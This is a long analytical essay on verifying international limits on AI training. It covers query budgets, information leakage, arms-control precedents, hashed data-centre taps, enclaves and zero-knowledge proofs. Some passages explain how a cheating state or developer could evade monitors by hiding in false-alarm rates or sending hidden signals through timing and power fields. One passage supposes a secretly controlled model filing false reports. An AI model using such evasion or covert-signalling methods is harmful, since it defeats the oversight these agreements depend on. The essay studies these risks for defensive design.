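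In other cases, a small amount of leakage may be harmless, as with part of a long encryption key. If the first 40 answers did no harm and the 41st did harm worth 50, the parties should use all 40 and stop, because all further queries combined would add less than 13 in benefit.

| Harm from leakage | Best number of queries | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every answer | 32 | 81% |
| 6 for each of the first ten, then 0.5 each | 45 | 90% |
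| 8 for each of the first ten, then 0.5 each | 0 | 0% |
| None for the first 40, then 50 at once | 40 | 87% |
| 0.1 for the first answer, 0.2 for the second, and so on | 19 | 62% |

The last row represents answers that reveal more as a rival combines them. An agreement would probably have to deal with several of these patterns at once, since a developer's archive contains both short and long secrets. The parties could forbid questions about the short secrets and base the budget on what remained.

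### When no amount of monitoring suits both sides

Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in arms control that leaves the same kind of empty range, and their model gives a formula for the minimum. An attempt to arm in secret costs a state k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The monitoring state can offer concessions to reward compliance, or turn to war or an arms race.

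Leaving out the model's discount for later payoffs, a deal can deter secret arming only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the other state gains if it arms successfully instead of being punished. The bracketed term is the probability that the reward ends, either because the attempt to arm succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons, or because it fails and monitoring exposes it.

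Suppose S is 1, G is 5, λ is 10 percent and k is 0.05. Monitoring must then catch a failed attempt at least 39 percent of the time. If λ, the chance of arming successfully, doubles to 20 percent, the minimum rises to 94 percent. If λ stays at 10 percent but the agreement is worth twice as much, so that S is 2, the minimum falls to 14 percent. States that would lose a lot in an arms race can therefore manage with less monitoring.

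The maximum is the point beyond which the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The state could promise not to exploit this information, but nothing would enforce the promise.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman also show that without a deal, a state stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, even when its rival already knows that it is arming. By the same logic, an inspected party that refuses to answer a query may have done nothing wrong.

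### Iraq, warships and missiles

The model implies three possible outcomes. If one state can already see enough from outside, the two can reach an agreement without inspections. If it can't, but inspections would reveal little else, they can reach an agreement that includes inspections. If inspections would reveal too much, they can't reach an agreement at all. Coe and Vaynman look for these outcomes in three periods.

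In Iraq, the trade-off was severe because the same people and places served both the weapons programmes and the regime's survival. The Special Security Office hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would reveal how his guards protected him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons activity to hide.

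Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the ships without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so verifying limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. The Allies had already shown in defeated Germany that intrusive inspection could work. But the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Part of the danger was that France, an ally, might stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack, on which it relied.

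The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the SALT I talks, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. The American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory that worked much like a verifier that answers only yes or no. It would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

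### Objections to the theory

These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for the failure of many negotiations. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents had something to object to only because the trade-off was severe. The two explanations are hard to separate, since opponents of an agreement also have reason to exaggerate the danger to secrets.

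Other researchers object that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost after the 2003 invasion. But the group worked in a country that American forces occupied, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have done while Saddam was in power.

The model also assumes that both states know each other's costs and prospects, and that monitoring never accuses an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest chance of false accusation would make deals harder without changing the main result. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, examines what happens when states are unsure of each other. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make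 an agreement possible. A state that is almost certain its rival will cheat has no reason to sign, but if a change of leadership makes the state less certain, a heavily monitored agreement may become worth the risk. She also describes how states that had relied on informal restraint grow less sure of each other and sign lightly monitored agreements as a precaution.

The limits of the range can change even when the weapons stay the same. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) stresses that the trade-off depends on what each side believes it needs to know and to hide. Soviet leaders changed their minds about secrecy in the mid-1980s, and joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests led both superpowers to revise their views of what their instruments could detect. An empty range may therefore reflect untested beliefs, and joint trials of an automated verifier could be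 useful before the two sides negotiate a number.

Baker (2023) is more optimistic, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of verifying AI chips would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Almost every country accepted a duty to declare where its civil nuclear plants are, and the superpowers went further by telling each other where they based their nuclear weapons. The strongest monitoring systems of each main type have had no known major failures. Baker's conclusion depends on secure ways to inspect chips that nobody had yet developed, and on states caring enough about AI risks to accept the burden.

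### Why AI is a hard case

Whether the range is empty depends partly on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who distinguish two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. The harder this is, the more monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely the technology is used alongside other activities. Wider use means an inspector will see more unrelated secrets.

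Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise and are separate from most other activities. A fermenter, by contrast, may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. American and Soviet negotiators faced similar trouble when they tried repeatedly to limit anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet side wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the United States was unwilling to expose what else its spacecraft could do.

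Daley places large AI computing clusters between these cases. They are visible and use a great deal of power, but the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country could bring its chips into use and where it had shortages.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. However, it argues that an agreement limited to superintelligence could succeed even if the trade-off were not ideal. This fits the formula above, in which states need less monitoring when they would save more by avoiding a race. It would not reassure a state that expected to win the race and keep its lead.

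### Better analysis helps both the inspector and the spy

New technology might let a verifying party learn more from less access. Harack expects new tools to make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Vaynman has been more cautious. In the podcast *How Technology Changes Arms Control*, Vaynman and Hodges (2021) discussed Vaynman's article "Better Monitoring and Better Spying", which considers drones, small satellites, AI and 3D printing.

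Daley applies the same concern to AI. Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the evidence. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with data on power use, satellite images, hiring and publications. Daley describes a cycle in which an inspected state that fears this allows less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The verifying state then asks for more access, and the inspected state, expecting the worst, becomes still more reluctant. A better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

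In the price calculation, better analysis raises both q and c, so the result depends on which grows faster:

| Chance that a query exposes the violation | Harm per answer | Best number of queries | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 32 | 81% |
| 10% | 2 | 16 | 81% |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 61% |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

If analysis doubles both the harm and the detection from each query, the parties need half as many queries for the same detection probability, and the total harm is unchanged. Analysis raises the total harm for a given detection probability only if it increases the harm per query by a larger factor than the detection per query.

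There is some reason to expect that it will. A rival can store the answers and reanalyze them with better software, so the inspected party has to allow for tools that do not yet exist. The verifier can recheck old records too, but finding a secret training run years later may be of little use. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

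A fixed list of verdicts limits the cycle, however. Forty four-way verdicts carry at most 80 bits, and even the best software cannot extract more, though it may make those bits more valuable. Daley's argument therefore applies more strongly to a system that hands over logs of chip use than to one that releases only short verdicts.

The cycle also has a political part, for which Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. The instruments determine how likely a monitor is to catch a violation, but governments decide what probability is enough. During debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this would be, and opponents could treat any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the treaty. In the example with a maximum of 40 queries, an opponent could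 block agreement just by persuading a government to require 90 percent detection instead of 80. That would take 45 queries, so no number would be acceptable to both parties.

### Who could estimate the values

Nobody has reliable figures for V or c. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 ways to verify limits on AI research by weighing benefits such as effectiveness against drawbacks that include loss of privacy, and calls the result "an informal assessment". Such a ranking may be enough to decide which methods to develop first, but setting a query budget requires numerical values.

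The party that knows most about each value also has reason to misstate it. An inspected party that wants fewer queries can exaggerate the harm each answer does. If the true harm is 1 per answer and it claims 2, the budget falls from 32 queries to 18 and the detection probability from 81 to 60 percent. If it claims 5, the budget falls to zero. A verifying party can raise the budget from 32 to 45 by doubling its estimate of V. If both parties exaggerate by the same factor, the budget is still right, because it depends only on the ratio of V to c.

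Having the verifying party state a minimum and the inspected party a maximum does not solve this. Suppose the verifying party would accept 80 percent detection, which takes 32 queries, and the inspected party could safely answer 40. If the first claims to need 90 percent, which takes 45 queries, and the second claims it can answer only 30, they will seem to be 15 queries apart. Each may only be trying to bargain for a better deal, but they could fail to agree even though any budget from 32 to 40 queries would suit them both.

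Some secrets are also difficult to value without revealing them. Between the wars, Britain could hardly explain that it opposed inspections because its stocks were low. A government's own estimates may also be unreliable. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would embarrass the military without weakening the country. An AI developer's security staff might similarly exaggerate what a verdict would reveal, since they would be blamed for a leak but get no credit for an agreement.

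V is no easier to estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may see very large benefits in cheating and may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. How much a verifying party should give up to catch a cheating state depends on how dangerous that party thinks the forbidden system would be, and even experts with no stake in the answer disagree about that.

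Tests could narrow the disagreement over leakage. Daley proposes that the parties measure what a verifier reveals under repeated queries, including when someone combines the answers with other data, and give the inspected party evidence of what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Experiments on six narrow verification tasks have shown one way to measure and reduce leakage, though Daley cautions that they do not show the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. A panel trusted by both sides could run the tests and publish its conclusions without the sensitive details. The panel could estimate how much a rival would learn, but only the inspected party would know how much harm that would do.

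The two developers could also discourage exaggeration by giving each other the same budget. A developer that overstated the harm from answering would then also limit its own questions. This works best when the developers are evenly matched. Suppose the leading developer loses 2 from each answer it gives and gains 0.5 from each answer it receives. Its net loss is 1.5, so it would prefer a budget of 24 queries each way. Its rival loses 0.5 and gains 2, so it would want as many queries as possible, even if it had no interest in catching a violation.

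## Running many checks but releasing few answers

The verifier in the two-developer case reports on each record separately, so every check uses a query. It could instead read 300 records, keep the individual results private, and release one verdict on the whole batch, "pass" if it found no violation and "fail" if it found at least one. The detection probability stays at 95 percent because it depends on how many records the verifier reads. The answers can reveal at most one bit, down from 600.

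| What the verifier releases after 300 checks | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One of four verdicts on each record | 4^300 | 600 bits |
| Pass or fail on each record | 2^300 | 300 bits |
| The number of violating records | 301 | 8.2 bits |
| "Pass", or the name of one violating record | 301 | 8.2 bits |
| "Pass", "fail" or "error" for the batch | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| "Pass" or "fail" for the batch | 2 | 1 bit |

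This changes whether a query is worth asking. A query about one random record had a 1 percent chance of exposing a violation worth 100 to catch, so it was not worth asking if the answer did harm worth 1. A query about 300 random records has a 95 percent chance, which gives it an expected value of 95, and its answer does much the same harm. A developer that could safely answer 100 queries but not 228 could safely answer this one.

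No useful inspection could reveal much less. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proves a lower bound on the information leaked by any test that accepts or rejects evidence. The paper is about proving that a person wrote a text, but the formula also applies to inspections. If the verifying party thinks compliance and cheating are equally likely, a test that catches 95 percent of violations and never flags an innocent party must reveal at least 0.83 bits. This information is about whether the inspected party complied, which that party has agreed to show.

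When verdicts are combined, the number of checks depends mainly on computing time. If each check takes a minute, 300 take five hours and all 10,000 take about a week. A verifier that only read the logs could read all of them each quarter and still release only a single bit. It would need to sample only if each check took longer, for example because it involved rerunning the job.

### What a single verdict leaves out

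A "fail" does not identify the violating record. The verifying party could find one by repeatedly querying half of the remaining records, which would take nine more queries for a batch of 300. Alternatively, the rules could let the verifier name one violating record whenever a batch fails. Each answer would then release at most 8.2 bits, and a batch that passed would still release only the word "pass".

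The verdict also hides how serious the violation is. If 100 of the 10,000 records are violations, a sample of 300 contains about three of them on average. If 1,000 are violations, it contains about 30. Separate verdicts would let the verifying party estimate the scale of the cheating, but a combined verdict is almost certain to be "fail" in both cases.

Mistakes by the verifier become harder to notice, because a broken verifier that passed every batch would look the same as a working one that had found nothing. False alarms also do more damage, because one mistaken flag among 300 checks fails the whole batch.

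The parties could still estimate the miss rate by planting violations, but each violation would need its own batch of invented records. Putting 100 violations in one batch would be useless, because even a verifier that missed nine in ten would almost certainly catch at least one and fail the batch. These test verdicts need not count against the budget, as long as the verifier has no access to real records during the test.

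The parties also need rules for forming batches. A batch of one record is an ordinary query. If a batch of 299 records passes and the same batch with one more record fails, the verifying party knows that the added record caused the failure. Setting a minimum batch size and drawing each batch at random would prevent both problems.

### Committing to the records before choosing the sample

Cankaya describes how rival states could run checks like these inside a data centre. The system is a design, which Cankaya published in June 2026 as a working draft and invited others to correct. It works as follows:

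1. Devices called network taps sit on the links between the AI chips and the outside world. They compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifying party.
2. The inspected party keeps the traffic itself. An optical splitter gives it a copy of everything the taps send, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left. It also keeps a manifest, which lists the jobs that the hashes belong to.
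3. Later, the verifying party picks a random sample of the hashes. It sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed facility on the inspected party's premises.
4. The inspected party supplies the data behind those hashes. If any data is missing or no longer matches its hash, the inspected party has failed the challenge.
5. Each side's own machine checks the data against the manifest, reruns the computation and judges whether the job complied.
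6. The machines compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. Both parties receive the same copy.

The hashes commit the inspected party to its records before it knows which ones the verifying party will choose. It can still falsify records in advance, but it can't alter the chosen records afterwards.

Each side relies on its own machine because neither would trust the other's. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One of their systems, CIVET, analysed sensor readings from warheads and showed inspectors only a go or no-go result. An AI check needs far more computing than that, so in Cankaya's design a small trusted device sends the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips. These chips do not receive the answer that the inspected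 party has claimed, so a compromised chip could not simply return it.

Rerunning a job exactly is difficult because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. The inspected party would have to record the type of chip, the software versions and how it divided the work among the chips. For jobs in which a trained model answers requests, the party would also have to log how many requests the model processed together, since this number changes from moment to moment.

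Requiring the machines to agree also protects the inspected party. If the verifying party's machine encoded a secret in its verdict, that verdict would differ from the other machines' verdicts and no result would be released. The missing result could still carry one bit, so the parties would need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

By default, a clean inspection releases only the hashes that the verifier checked. If it finds a violation, it could also release pointers to the suspicious data. If it could mark any combination of 300 records, the marks could carry up to 300 bits, so a strict budget would let it mark only one record.

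Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a more detailed design for the taps. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would also scrub the timing and address fields of the traffic, where the inspected party could otherwise hide messages. Some of those fields need random values, which the two sides would generate together with a coin-flip protocol so that neither controls the result. The same method could choose the sample of records. The taps sit at the boundary of the data centre and are meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of a secret training run unrecorded, though they would not directly stop the run itself.

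### Why later sampling helps when the budget runs out

Running out of queries is less dangerous for the verifying party when hashes are stored, because it can challenge old records later. Suppose it uses its only query of the quarter in week four, and its rival starts a forbidden run in week five. The next quarter's query can check 300 records from the old quarter as well as 300 from the new one while still releasing only one verdict. This again gives a 95 percent chance of detecting the old run.

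This depends on the agreement lasting. A developer that expected it to end in December could cheat in November without worrying about the next quarter's query, unless it still had to keep records and answer challenges for some time after that. The inspected party also has to store all the data it hashed, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as a challenge is possible.

### An auditor in a box

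Sampling controls which records the verifier reads, but the parties must also agree on which questions it asks about them. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes that both parties sign a plan that lists these questions. An open-source language model carries out the plan inside a secure enclave. The model never evaluates a question outside the plan, and both parties must sign any change.

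The protocol mainly applies to a dispute between AI companies and their customers. Companies want to monitor conversations for dangerous uses, but some customers want them to keep no data at all, because a monitor that detects weapons research could just as easily be made to detect political opinions. The protocol lets customers verify that monitoring stays within the agreed scope.

An early open-source prototype, the "auditor in a box", runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave. A plan specifies the inputs, each step of code or model prompting, and the permitted outputs. In one example, a filter first checks the company's question against its published monitoring policy. The model then applies the question to the conversations, and a final filter checks the result for personal information before release. Because the final filter can be ordinary code with fixed behaviour,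 it can limit the output to a single bit whatever the model writes.

The release rate can be very low. In one proposed use, an outside evaluator with access to an AI company's systems identifies the important question, such as whether the company trains on certain personal data. The box then outputs a one-bit answer each week. Over five years that releases about 260 bits, compared with 4,000 for a hundred four-way queries a quarter. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the box was still connected to the company's real systems, because even correct answers would be useless if they were about the wrong data.

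Like Rowstron's prototype, the box relies on a commercial enclave, which Cankaya does not expect rival states to trust.

Another approach spreads the work over several computers so that none of them sees everything. In *Sharing The Secret* (2026), each round of monitoring reveals one bit, which shows whether the system has broken a rule. Unless enough of the monitor's computers collude, they learn only what they can infer from the series of bits. The method also hides the rule from the monitored party, which would stop a cheat from learning what the verifier looks for. But the monitored party then can't tell whether the rule concerns compliance or a trade secret. A jointly signed plan solves this problem by showing the rule to both sides, but that also lets a cheat read it.

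### What a zero-knowledge proof hides

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspected party runs the computation itself and produces a proof that anyone can check. The proof reveals only that the statement it proves is true, and the verifying party's machines don't need access to the records. Cankaya would replace the sealed facility with such proofs if they became practical.

Arms control researchers have built a physical version of this approach. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an imaging system for confirming warheads that protects sensitive information about their shape. The demonstration included a correct match and a correct rejection.

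A proof that 300 records comply reveals that they comply, and failure to produce one suggests that they don't, so asking for a proof reveals the same one bit as a combined verdict. The statement being proved may reveal other information too. For example, most proof systems for AI hide a model's weights but require its architecture, such as the number of layers, to be public.

A proof can reveal much more, depending on the statement it proves. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to a model's weights before an auditor chooses some test texts, then proves the model's loss on those texts. The earlier commitment prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. This could help verify the limits on perplexity that OpenAI's leaders proposed, since perplexity can be calculated directly from the loss.

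However, the auditor learns the loss itself, which can reveal about ten bits if the figure is accurate to one part in a thousand. A proof that the loss was within the agreed range would reveal at most one bit. Letting the auditor choose the texts is also risky. Liang and colleagues note that a low loss on a particular text is the usual sign that a model has memorised it, so a rival could use the audit to find out what a developer had trained on, even though the weights stayed hidden.

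### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures from systems that run on different hardware, so the figures are not directly comparable. The three systems below each used one data-centre chip.

| What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
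| One step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| The main operations in a test on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. This is partly because AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it has to handle the layers one at a time to fit on one chip.

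For the two developers, proving one random step from each of 300 fine-tuning jobs would take one chip about 21 hours at the slowest of these speeds. Proving every step of a single 10,000-step job would take the same chip 29 days. Sampling therefore makes the proofs practical for small models, but it might miss a forbidden job that contained mostly permitted steps.

Proving a model's output is getting faster. The company Attestable reports proving the output of a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens a second. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take 39 seconds.

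Zero-knowledge proofs cannot yet verify the largest training runs. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months to build and would slow training by less than 10 percent. Their design would keep the architecture secret and check the arithmetic the chips performed, whereas existing systems prove a simplified version of it. They list 13 open problems and expect special verification chips to take six to ten years.

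### When a check needs outside judgement

These proofs cover computations, but some checks depend on a person's opinion or a physical experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that there is no general way to make such checks zero-knowledge, even if the verifier spends much longer on them.

One of their examples is a company that claims to have designed a drug molecule that passes every laboratory test. A potential partner wants evidence, but the structure is secret. If the company could convince the partner without the partner having the molecule tested, a dishonest company could invent perfect test results for any molecule and send equally convincing messages. To avoid being fooled, the partner has to request a test of the molecule itself, which requires knowing the structure.

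The formal proof assumes that test results are random and unrelated to each other, so it may not apply to particular checks with more regular results. Debate between two AI systems does not help in general. If both have the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. Chiesa and colleagues prove that giving the secret only to the honest system does not solve the problem either.

The proposed solution is for the outside source to sign its answers. A laboratory could test the molecule for the company and sign the results. The company could then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results supporting its claim, without revealing the molecule to the partner. The laboratory would still see the molecule, and both sides would have to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

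In the two-developer case, the hard part is judging whether a job logged as customer service was really training. If a fixed AI model makes that judgement, the developer could in principle prove that the model read the record and approved it, though for a highly capable model the proof would take a great deal of computation. If a human expert makes it, the expert must read the record and sign an opinion. The rival learns only the verdict, but the developer has to trust the expert with its secrets.

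### Leaks that the budget does not count

A query budget limits only the information released through the official channel. Suppose the verifying party's machine could signal one bit a second through tiny changes in its power use. During a five-hour inspection, it could send 18,000 bits this way, compared with one bit in the official verdict.

Cankaya argues that a slow hidden channel out of the main data centre does little harm, because a cheat could not send much forbidden work through it. At a thousand bits a second, smuggling out the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years. But Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter in the sealed facility, where the verifying party controls machines that handle the inspected party's model weights and customer data.

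The facility might need only three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. The inspected party could also receive each outgoing message and resend it at a random time, removing anything hidden in the light signal or its timing. With zero-knowledge proofs, the facility would contain none of the verifying party's machines. None of these measures helps if the verifying party recruits a guard or an inspector.

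A budget that counts only verdicts also misses some official messages. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes shows how busy the data centre is, much as the trucks at Votkinsk showed how busy the missile factory was. The parties could hide this by adding dummy hashes at quiet times. Cankaya's proposal also lets the inspected party publish labels showing which hashes belong to answers and which to file downloads. The labels would help the verifying party choose useful samples but would also reveal what kinds of work the data centre does and when.

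For a whole agreement, Daley sets a standard called filterability, which requires that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from all other information and that the inspected party can verify how they handled it. The experiments on six narrow verification tasks could not test a standard this high. Daley considers it conjecture that monitoring of AI chips could meet it against a hostile state. Even if it did, safeguards inside the agreement could not limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

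## False alarms and the questions that follow them

Combining 300 checks into one verdict reduces their leakage to about one bit, and a "pass" requires no further answers. After a "fail", the verifying party will want to know what the verifier found, and an innocent developer will want to show that it complied. Both require more answers, which can leak more information. A compliant developer may therefore lose more secrets through the questions that follow false alarms than through the verdicts themselves.

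This calculation is illustrative and does not come from the literature. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, and an audit consists of 300 checks and one verdict. The chance that 300 innocent records all escape a flag is 0.999^300, or 74 percent, so a fully compliant developer fails 26 percent of its audits. If each failure opens a follow-up of 40 questions, each with four possible answers, the follow-up can reveal up to 80 bits. Follow-ups therefore leak up to about 21 bits per audit on average, compared with one bit for the verdict.

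A failed audit would also be weak evidence of a violation. Suppose one audit in 20 concerns a developer that has hidden forbidden training in 1 percent of its records. Out of 1,000 audits, 50 involve a violation, and about 48 of those fail. About 246 of the other 950 fail too, so only 16 percent of failures involve a real violation.

| Innocent records wrongly flagged | Compliant audits that fail | Chance that a failure is a real violation | Average follow-up leakage for a compliant party |
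|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 76 bits |
| 0.1% | 26% | 16% | 21 bits |
| 0.017% | 5% | 50% | 4 bits |
| 0.0034% | 1% | 83% | 0.8 bits |

To keep failures to 5 percent of compliant audits, the verifier can flag only about one innocent record in 5,850. That is a demanding standard for an AI model judging what a job was for.

False alarms also limit how many records a verifier should read. With a combined verdict, reading all 10,000 records reveals no more than reading 300. But if the verifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent records, a compliant developer would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing when all 10,000 are read. To keep that developer's chance of failing to 5 percent, the verifier could wrongly flag no more than one innocent record in 195,000.

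### Hiding among false alarms, and causing them

A developer that cheats can blame its failed audits on a known error rate. If each developer faces four audits a year and compliant developers fail 26 percent of theirs, then 28 percent of compliant developers fail at least two in a year, so a rival cannot easily disprove a cheating developer's claim that its two failures were bad luck.

A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or software that mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. Inspections deter cheating less if a cheat can blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifying party treats every error as a deliberate violation.

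Cankaya's draft argues that random sampling takes few resources as a defence because it has to catch a cheat only once. In the online discussion of the draft, one reader objected that AI inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade the other side to disregard them. Another added that a cheat could let its violations be sampled, keeping them within the normal rate of errors while its rival learned from the false alarms to ignore flags. The second reader also argued that the false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish, whoever runs it.

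The objection is strong against a system that acts on flags alone. Suppose the verifying party tires of false alarms and investigates only one failed audit in four. A violation that fails the audit 96 percent of the time would then be exposed only 24 percent of the time, below the 32 percent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example of two countries that pause AI development. Punishing every failure without investigating would not help either. A compliant country would be punished after 26 percent of its audits, which makes compliance less attractive and raises the threshold from 32 to 49 percent.

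The verifying party can abuse false alarms too. If a failure triggers an 80-bit follow-up and the verifying party faces no penalty for false alarms, it has reason to prefer an oversensitive verifier. It might press for a vague definition of forbidden training, or oppose every change that would make the verifier more accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would get a follow-up after almost every audit.

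The rival could also use a false alarm as a signal. A model it secretly controlled might report a violation whenever the developer used a certain training technique. An investigation would find the accusation false, but the rival would already have learned that the developer used the technique.

### Limiting the number of faults

A machine can send the same kind of signal by breaking down. In Cankaya's design, which releases a result only if the machines agree, a deliberate wrong answer blocks the result and can reveal one bit. So the parties would agree on a fault rate above which they become suspicious.

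The rate would have to allow for accidental breakdowns. Suppose the parties run one audit a week and 2 percent of audits fail for technical reasons. An honest machine will then average about one fault a year, but it will have more than two faults in 9 percent of years and more than three in 2 percent. A limit of three faults a year therefore seems reasonable, although a dishonest machine could add about two deliberate faults in a typical year without exceeding it.

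Those faults could reveal more than one bit each because their timing carries information. There are 23,479 ways to place up to three faults among 52 weekly audits, so a year's faults could carry up to 14.5 bits. With one audit a quarter and one permitted fault, the limit is 2.3 bits.

Rerunning a failed audit would remove most random faults, but the number of attempts can also carry information. If the verifying party can see whether an audit took one, two, three or four attempts, it may learn two bits. The machines could instead make all their attempts inside the sealed facility and release the result at a fixed time. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries the parties should accept.

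One reader of Cankaya's draft worried that the inspected party might also manipulate the allowance for faults, since it controls how its jobs correspond to the hashes. An inspected party that expected to fail an audit would prefer that the system break down. The parties could reduce this temptation by requiring a new audit of the same records after every fault. Cankaya also wants them to test the system before they rely on it, so that they know which errors are normal and where they come from.

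### Requiring more evidence before a "fail"

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to fail an audit only if the verifier flags at least two or three records. The table assumes that the verifier flags 0.1 percent of innocent records and every violating one, and that a cheat has spread its violation over 1 percent of its records.

| Flags needed to fail | Checks | Compliant audits that fail | Violations caught |
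|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 26% | 96% |
| 2 | 300 | 3.7% | 84% |
| 2 | 430 | 7% | 95% |
| 3 | 571 | 2% | 95% |

With 300 checks, requiring a second flag cuts false alarms by a factor of seven but lets four times as many violations through. More checks make up for this, and with a combined verdict they take computing time but leak no additional bits. The rule works badly against a violation that fits into one or two records, because such a violation could never produce three flags by itself. The rule also assumes that false flags are independent, but a new kind of customer job that looked like training might set off dozens at once.

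Nuclear inspectors face the same trade-off with measurement errors. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes two tests that inspectors use together. One compares the operator's figure for each item with the inspector's own measurement and raises an alarm if the shortfall exceeds about three standard deviations of the measurement error. The other adds up the differences across the sample, so it can reveal a pattern of small shortfalls that would not raise an alarm individually. An AI verifier could likewise score each record for suspicion and add up the scores.

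If errors are normally distributed, an innocent item exceeds a threshold of three standard deviations about 0.13 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is then roughly 6 percent for a sample of 48 canisters and 33 percent for 300 job records. A threshold that suits a small sample may therefore be too low for a large one.

In an example from Burr and colleagues, inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. This requires the measurement error to have a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms. With the same standard deviation, the detection probability would fall to about 83 percent if they allowed only a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and to 62 percent if they set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations. To raise the detection probability and also have fewer false alarms,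 inspectors have to reduce the standard deviation. They can use more accurate instruments or measure more items, though measuring more items reduces only the random part of the error.

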